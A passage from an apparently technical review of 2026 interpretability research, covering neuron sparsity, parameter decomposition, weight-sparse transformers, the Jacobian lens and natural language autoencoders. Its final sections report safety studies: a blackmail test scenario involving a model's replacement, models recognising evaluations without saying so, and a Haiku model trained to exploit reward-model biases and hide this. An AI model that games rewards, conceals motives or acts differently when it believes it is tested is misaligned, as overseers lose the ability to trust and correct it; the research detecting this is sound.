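Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. In every layer and for every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

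For a model with a loss of 2, an increase of this size means that the typical probability of the right next token falls by about 6%. Weak activations, even taken together, therefore cannot account for most of the model's average performance. But the same average increase could come from serious failures on a few tokens, for example if the right token became 330 times less likely in 1% of cases and the rest were unaffected.

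Sparse activity is not evidence that a neuron has a single meaning. Lecomte's neuron for dogs and airplanes would also be strongly active on a few inputs and inactive on the rest.

### Larger models, smaller shares, more neurons

Tigges's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons each needs per token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed per token still rose, because the larger models have so many more neurons.

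| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For explaining a prediction, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total. An explanation of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have to cover 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect label. This is consistent with Arora's 200 neurons, because choosing between "is" and "are" is a much narrower task than preserving all of the model's predictions. The two studies also removed neurons differently. The larger counts come from setting neurons to zero, which removes a neuron's constant contribution as well as its response to the input, so they may include neurons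 that matter only for their average value.

inneratom-ai found two further reasons for caution about the original figure. Tigges and colleagues left one part of each layer alone, a shared expert that is active on every token. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. This implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer, more than the 320 kept from all the chosen experts together. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit, so the correction weakens the result without overturning it.

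The other reason is that a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so it can look selective simply because the router has already sorted its inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's own groups. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

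Despite its title, this study measures only sparsity. It provides no evidence about whether 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether researchers can describe what neurons do. They named three ways neurons could have failed this test. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description to cover, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they will be active.

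To count a neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar traces into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, and those with several had only a few. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

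Under this method of counting, two inputs that look unrelated count as one mode if they reach the neuron by the same route and later neurons use the result in the same way. This definition suits someone who wants to understand the computation, but the number of modes is not directly comparable with older counts of polysemantic neurons, which relied on how similar the inputs looked to people.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. A second model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

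Random text is an easy comparison. It rules out descriptions that are empty or wrong about the general topic, but "place names in the western United States" might still score well for the Colorado neuron, since random passages seldom mention such places. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. A description that lists unrelated things could also score highly, such as "cats or cars" for a neuron that responds to both.

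The base rate matters too. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and predictions of its activity are right 95% of the time both when it is active and when it is not. In 100,000 passages, they would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

The second test is more demanding because it changes the model's computation. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. An irrelevant description would repair little, and so would one that identified the right topic but not the right tokens. The remaining 27% is a substantial error for a single neuron,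 and a result for one neuron does not show how well a model would work with many simulated neurons at once. Errors may build up, as they did in the replacement models that Ameisen's group made from transcoders.

In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore capture at least one cause of each neuron's activity. They could still omit others, since text about cats alone might activate a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

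All three tests favour strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence there, in roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range. The model depends more on stronger activations, and the neuron's description explains them better.

### Unrelated inputs with the same output

A neuron can have a simple effect on a model's output even if the inputs that activate it have nothing in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these effects in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

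This is the output side of the confusion that Ait Hou and Hwa found with the word "bank". The two questions share an answer, so the network does not need separate neurons for them. The neuron also shows why poles matter, because it promotes "John" only when its activation is negative.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each neuron has only one output vector, which it can scale or reverse, so a neuron that added both dogs and airplanes to the residual stream would do so every time it was active, and the test should detect it. However, the count could miss contributions that their method cannot translate into a recognisable concept.

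Shone and Dunlap examined two other reasons researchers had given for no longer trying to interpret individual neurons. The first was that the same concept seems to have different representations in different layers. But when they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Reading a fact from the network is therefore possible in principle, though it takes more work than finding a single "fact neuron".

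### What readable neurons are good for

Neurons have worked better in practice than the low scores of 2023 would suggest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Smith's group had seen SAE entries do worse than an ordinary probe on a similar task. Neurons need no training or labels, however, and Shone and Dunlap could steer models with them about as well as with trained methods.

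Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. In another case study, most methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared only to hide it, and neurons helped show how. Both tasks require understanding what changed inside a model, so a more accurate classifier would not be enough.

The essay's critics mostly object that it promises too much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford told MIT Technology Review that it amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

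Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a label for a neuron is a small part of an explanation. Someone who knew the main function of every neuron in a model would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce each token. Potts's remark was fairer to the essay than it is to the evidence as a whole, since the experiments by Tigges and by Shone and Dunlap appeared a month later. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata thinks some readers have taken his claims too far and that he considers the importance of combinations of neurons an open question.

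testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of test prompts affects what results like Goodfire's can show, because people wanted to interpret models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's description may hold up across ordinary text and fail on a strange prompt. Weak activations are a particular worry, since a response that hardly matters on average could matter a great deal in a rare case. A good score on an audit that ignores them is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

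### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

Even if most neurons have one main job, there may still be superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that a typical well-trained transformer, with no capacity to spare, compresses extra features into the residual stream along nearly orthogonal directions, but does not do the same with its MLP neurons.

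One of her reasons is that the stream needs compression much more. Far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions, so their outputs must overlap. She also expects that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the network would probably gain too little from using neurons to correct the errors. Her remaining reason is that one weight decomposition method finds fewer active parts in MLP layers than there are neurons.

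The theory described earlier gives her position some support, because computing new features takes much more width than storing them. The stream mainly stores information for later layers, and the MLP blocks compute with it.

Her view also fits the measurements better than either extreme, because it allows for both the signs of crowding that Liu and colleagues found in the output layer and neurons that seldom contribute two unrelated concepts. It is still a belief about typical models, and legible neurons alone cannot confirm her claim about the stream. If she is right, researchers can read what an MLP block writes from its neurons, but they need another method to separate the features once they are in the stream.

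## Explaining the weights, or training them to be sparse

Neurons and dictionary entries both describe activations. Goodfire points out in a summary of its own work that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. Those computations depend on the weights. Some researchers therefore split the weights of a trained network into simple parts, and others train networks with so few nonzero weights that a person can follow the connections.

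### What activations leave open

A layer's activations do not depend on the weights that come after it. The flat-price network has two hidden neurons, which represent floor area and distance to the station. A second network with the same hidden layer, but an output weight of zero on the distance neuron, would have identical hidden activations for every flat. Analysing those activations alone therefore could not show that only the first network uses distance.

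Activations also carry structure that comes from the data. Suppose most flats are either small and central or large and remote. Their activations, measured from the average, lie near $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. A sparse autoencoder would probably give each group its own entry, because one entry is enough to reconstruct a typical flat. But these entries would describe the housing market, since the network has no part for either group and only multiplies area and distance by weights and adds the results. Structure in the data may also be why Heap's group found interpretable entries in transformers with random weights.

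Interventions such as the swap from Texas to California can show that a network uses a direction. Transcoders also describe more than the activations at a single place, but a transcoder is a different and usually much wider network, so it can compute a similar output in a different way.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They replaced all four MLP blocks of a small model with transcoders trained to preserve its final output. Some transcoders were trained on clean inputs from the original model, and others on inputs that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. When the researchers tested each kind on the inputs used to train the other, the damage to the model's predictions was 3 to 20 times greater. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which the original MLP blocks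 do not do.

### Splitting the weights into a sum

Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture and rewrites its weights as a sum. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They put all the weights into one long vector $\theta$ and look for components that add up to it:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c.$$

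A component can span several neurons, attention heads or layers. One component might store the fact that the sky is blue. Removing it should change the output only on inputs that require this fact.

Countless sets of components add up to the same weights, so APD uses three losses to choose among them. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input, keeps only the most influential components, and penalises any resulting change in the output. The simplicity loss penalises components that use more directions or more layers than they need.

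The researchers tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One was Elhage's toy model of superposition. With five features in two dimensions, its weight matrix has one column per feature and splits naturally into five components:

$$(w_1, w_2, w_3, w_4, w_5) = (w_1, 0, 0, 0, 0) + (0, w_2, 0, 0, 0) + \dots$$

If only the first feature is active, the first component alone gives nearly the same output as the full model, without the small false signals that overlap causes in the other outputs. APD found one component per feature in this model, even though the features overlap.

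The other two networks had to compute more nonlinear functions than they had neurons, one of them across several layers. APD again found a component for each function. The answer here is less secure than it seemed, because Bhagat and colleagues later found an unintended linear mixture in this task.

APD is impractical for larger models because every component is as big as the whole network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey split each weight matrix separately into pieces of rank one:

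$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each piece reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to one direction, $u_c$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a full-size component contains 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one piece contains only 3,840. Researchers can group pieces from different matrices afterwards.

This version also replaces the gradient estimates with a second network, which predicts the causal importance $g$ of every piece at every token. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a mask

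$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always stays, while one with $g = 0$ may be present, absent or anywhere in between. The output should stay the same whatever the masks are. Goodfire, in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, compares this to Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it.

Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would be a weaker test than applying random masks. If one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, even though the network uses both. Random masks usually remove the two by different amounts, so the output changes, which shows that the pieces matter.

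Random masks also rule out a lookup table, in which each training example has its own component that produces the right output for that example alone. A lookup table would pass the simpler test without describing the network at all. It fails with random masks because many of the other components stay partly switched on and make the output wrong.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Random masks can miss errors that add up. Suppose that 100 unimportant pieces each change an output slightly, half of them by $+1$ and half by $-1$. Under random masks, the total is typically about 3 in either direction. But if someone removes only the negative pieces, the total is 50. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a search for the most damaging masks. They call the result adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, since the abbreviation APD was taken. It has five losses:

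| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks the search finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | Causal importance, added up over all pieces and tokens |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that matter on many tokens |
| Weight difference | The gap between the sum of the pieces and the original weights |

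The frequency loss discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs. It multiplies the number of tokens $n$ on which a piece matters by $\log_2(1 + n)$. The penalty is about 4,480 for one piece that matters on 500 tokens, but about 3,990 in total for two pieces that each matter on 250 tokens.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and decomposed the 28 million outside the token embeddings. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces. At the end, 9,972 still mattered often enough to count as live, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance at each token.

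The decomposition took a lot of compute for such a small model. It used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount used to train the model, and each step included extra passes to update the damaging masks. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

With every piece switched on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The sum of all the pieces is therefore nearly complete, but the important pieces for each token leave out a good deal.

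The adversarial test was harder to pass. The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far the predictions moved. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks and 25 after 160 steps. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives about 67. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore still badly damages the model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a search can always exploit harmless noise, as in the example with 100 pieces, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

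VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of allowed pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

The method also explains some of the attention that the first attribution graphs left out. In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens. Both pieces span several heads, and removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it.

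### Six pieces or 150

VPD's most useful result for other methods is that a small circuit can easily mislead. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the fewest pieces that would preserve this prediction when they switched off the rest. Six were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. One group of these pieces carries the information that the previous word refers to a woman, and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

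The six pieces can produce "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the network that make different words more likely. When the researchers chose damaging masks for the remaining pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that took damaging masks into account kept 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. The researchers traced the main paths through these pieces but didn't explain all 150.

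Bushnaq and colleagues believe that most published methods for finding circuits have this weakness. Arora's circuits of about 200 neurons passed tests of sufficiency and necessity, but those tests did not search for damaging combinations among the other neurons. Such a circuit may still be useful for answering a narrow question about what drives a prediction, but it is less reliable as a list of everything the model uses.

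The researchers also edited the model by hand. They changed the direction written by a piece that responds to the start of an emoticon, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a small correction to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, had fewer side effects. When trained on ten examples, the correction disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model had unusually specialised pieces.

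VPD finds different pieces when it is run with different random seeds, but it should find the same ones every time if they are the network's true parts. The best match for a piece in another run had an average cosine similarity of 0.28. The directions that pieces read from and write to matched better, at about 0.5. For ordinary transcoders, which learn to reproduce the activations at each layer, the figures were 0.61 to 0.81, but they fell to between 0.35 and 0.44 when the researchers trained transcoders on the model's final output.

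Some of the instability probably comes from the objective, because a decomposition that only has to preserve the final output leaves much of the internal computation undetermined, as ordinary training does. Better agreement between runs would not prove that the parts are real, since the transcoders that agreed best also split features. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally valid decompositions.

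In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call VPD "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. A reader objected that it relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, whereas circuits for something like sustained deception might be active much of the time. The researchers replied that VPD can find pieces that are almost always active, and cited the pieces for recent tokens as an example, but that it would struggle to separate two circuits in the same layer if the model used both on every token. This limitation matters if the behaviour of most interest depends on circuits that are constantly active.

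### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the network itself simpler. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This method limits the connections themselves, whereas Sheppard's organizer encouraged regular activation patterns and Cammarata changed the architecture of InceptionV1.

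The limit discourages a network from spreading a concept over many neurons, because every extra connection uses up one of the few allowed. It also gives the residual stream special axes. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, a neuron that reads one coordinate with weights $(1, 0)$ has to read two, with weights of about $(0.71, 0.71)$. This rotation carries no penalty in an ordinary transformer, but here it doubles the number of connections the neuron needs. The optimiser was still AdamW, so a legible network does not require a different optimiser.

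To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that kept the loss at 0.15, roughly an 86% probability for the right answer, with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

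Some of this difference may come from counting single coordinates of the residual stream among the parts, since these coordinates mean little in a dense model. Counting better-chosen directions instead might make the dense circuits smaller.

### Matching quotation marks

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

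1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and ten other tokens get 0. The mark then receives

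$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 10} \approx 0.94$$

of the attention. If the second neuron's value is $+1$ for a double mark, $-1$ for a single mark and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs $+0.94$ or $-0.94$. The sign determines which mark the model predicts. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and checks whether the result is high enough. A flat list with one open bracket among ten tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2. But a nested list of 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

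Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model and found that it made the mistake. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. These tests are stronger evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted errors that nobody had been looking for. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar average, though different circuits could produce the same mistake.

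Gao and colleagues closely studied three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even among these, the bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without knowing the task. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work. The pruning tests fixed the unused parts at their average values, so they may have missed the kind of hidden dependence that VPD found in the princess sentence. The researchers acknowledge this is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

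Limiting a network's connections makes its individual coordinates meaningful, but another training run could still produce a different circuit for the same task, implementing a different algorithm, as happens with networks trained on modular addition.

### The cost, and the link to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it both more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

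Its value for large models therefore depends on whether sparse and dense networks work alike. To connect them, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" before every attention and MLP block, which translate activations between it and an existing dense model. The training required the prediction to be preserved when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

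They tried this on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. In another test, they changed a signal that distinguishes lines such as "while True", which need a colon, from lines such as "return True". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

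Both results suggest that the two models represent similar information, but they do not show that the dense model computes with it in the same way. Each bridge is essentially a sparse autoencoder whose entries are the sparse model's activations, so it could translate a signal successfully and still miss other things the dense model uses. The researchers suggest building bridges for narrow subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

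*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the approach to single weights. It reports that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers one by one, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. The zeros need no explanation, so this covers a large part of the network. However, a weight can still play different roles in different circuits, and the result does not carry over to dense models. To explain dense models this way, researchers would first have to find a similarly interpretable way to divide up their weights, as parameter decomposition attempts to do.

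## Translating internal states without taking the network apart

Bushnaq's group needed a lot of computation to decompose even a small language model. Someone auditing a large model may only need to know something specific, such as whether it has detected a bug in the code it is processing. Several methods are meant to describe what a network represents at a given moment without splitting it into parts.

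The simplest method is the linear probe, which researchers fit to labelled examples. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, as Smith's group found with harmful requests, but each one detects only the concept in its labels. Further training can also make them inaccurate. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to nearly chance accuracy after the model trained for another 1,500 steps. The model still represented the information, but along different directions, and a linear correction restored the probes' accuracy.

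### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no labels, because it uses the model's own vocabulary as its list of concepts. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculated how a small change in $h_\ell(t)$, the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, would change the final layer $L$, at that token and at every later token $u$. They then averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

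$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{u \ge t}\ \frac{\partial h_L(u)}{\partial h_\ell(t)}.$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's usual output step, in which $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The top of the resulting list contains the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either now or later.

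Averaging across prompts removes effects that depend on one particular prompt. Suppose a small step along some direction raises the score of "Japan" by 0.3 in one prompt and 0.2 in another, but raises the score of "soup" by 0.4 in the first and lowers it by 0.4 in the second. The average change is 0.25 for "Japan" and 0 for "soup".

An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the intermediate activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public assessment commissioned by Anthropic, attributes most of the new lens's measured advantage to the later tokens. After "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up soon.

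When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The reviewer was more impressed by interventions on questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. Replacing the unstated country's direction with another country's changed the answer. In the middle layers, this worked better than replacing the capital's direction, so the effect is unlikely to come only from the country's direction resembling the capital's.

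The lens has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and in roughly the first third of the model its lists are mostly noise. *R-Lens* suggests that much of this noise comes from the lens itself, because errors build up as the calculation runs backwards through many layers. A modified lens reduces these errors by treating some nonlinear factors as constants. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the original lens found the intermediate step, "Japan", at layer 14, and the modified lens found it at layer 2. In most of the models tested, removing the modified lens's direction for an intermediate step also damaged the answers more than removing the original lens's direction did.

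In October 2026, Anthropic described a further refinement called the J++ lens. Some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which distort an average that counts every position equally. The researchers therefore grouped the activations at each layer into clusters, fitted a separate Jacobian $J_{\ell,c}$ to each cluster $c$, and combined them with learned weights $\alpha_c$:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_c \alpha_c\, J_{\ell,c}.$$

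In practice, the weights mostly remove the clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still a single matrix per layer. It found the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version when combined with the *R-Lens* changes and a filter for spurious words.

It is less clear how much the lens adds to reading the transcript. One reader of the review tested the original version of the lens on a model that sometimes followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, while a classifier that weighed only the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

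### From an activation to text and back

A list of single words cannot express a thought such as "the user is probably not a native speaker". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to write descriptions of activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor has to predict the activation from those passages alone.

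If $z$ is the text and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of $\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

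The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of sampled words rather than numbers that can be adjusted slightly. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point.

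Minimizing reconstruction error doesn't require readable text, and some early runs drifted into gibberish while their reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions' readable style, and perhaps some of their content, comes from another model's guesses.

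On five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during reinforcement learning. Some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

They also tested whether the description was connected to what the model did next. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description already mentioned a rabbit at the end of that line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

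The most convincing success involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The case is convincing because the researchers had to look outside the transcript for these examples and could easily have found none.

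### Recognising a test without mentioning it

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

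To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each, and had a model check whether any description showed awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned being evaluated, and on 26% of problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure was below 1% for ordinary use of Claude.

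A response counts if even one of its tokens is flagged, so flagging 0.6% of tokens would produce the 26% figure if tokens were independent. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations, but they are not estimates of how strongly the model suspected a test. Random sampling can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed it less often than Claude's written reasoning did.

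Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect its beliefs. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations where they tried it.

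These checks show that the descriptions respond to the right things, but the verbalizer could still add conclusions that aren't in the activation. One description was counted as showing awareness of being tested because it called a problem "consistent with swebench task format". The activation might encode only a bug report in a well-known software project, and the verbalizer, itself a version of Claude, might add the link to the benchmark. More realistic prompts would lower measured awareness in that case too, because they remove the clues that point to a benchmark.

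Separate evidence makes it plausible that a model can recognise an evaluation without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A direct question may prompt the model to notice something it had missed earlier, so this does not settle what it recognised at the time.

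### Searching for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Haiku had learned to exploit those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of the odd behaviours.

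Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, and auditors with other tools succeeded in less than 3%. NLAs had little effect on how many odd behaviours the auditor found, but they helped it connect a behaviour it had already seen to the idea of reward-model bias. When the auditor could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

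The verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the documents. This weakens the evidence that its text came from the activation, though it doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models.

### Asking questions about an activation

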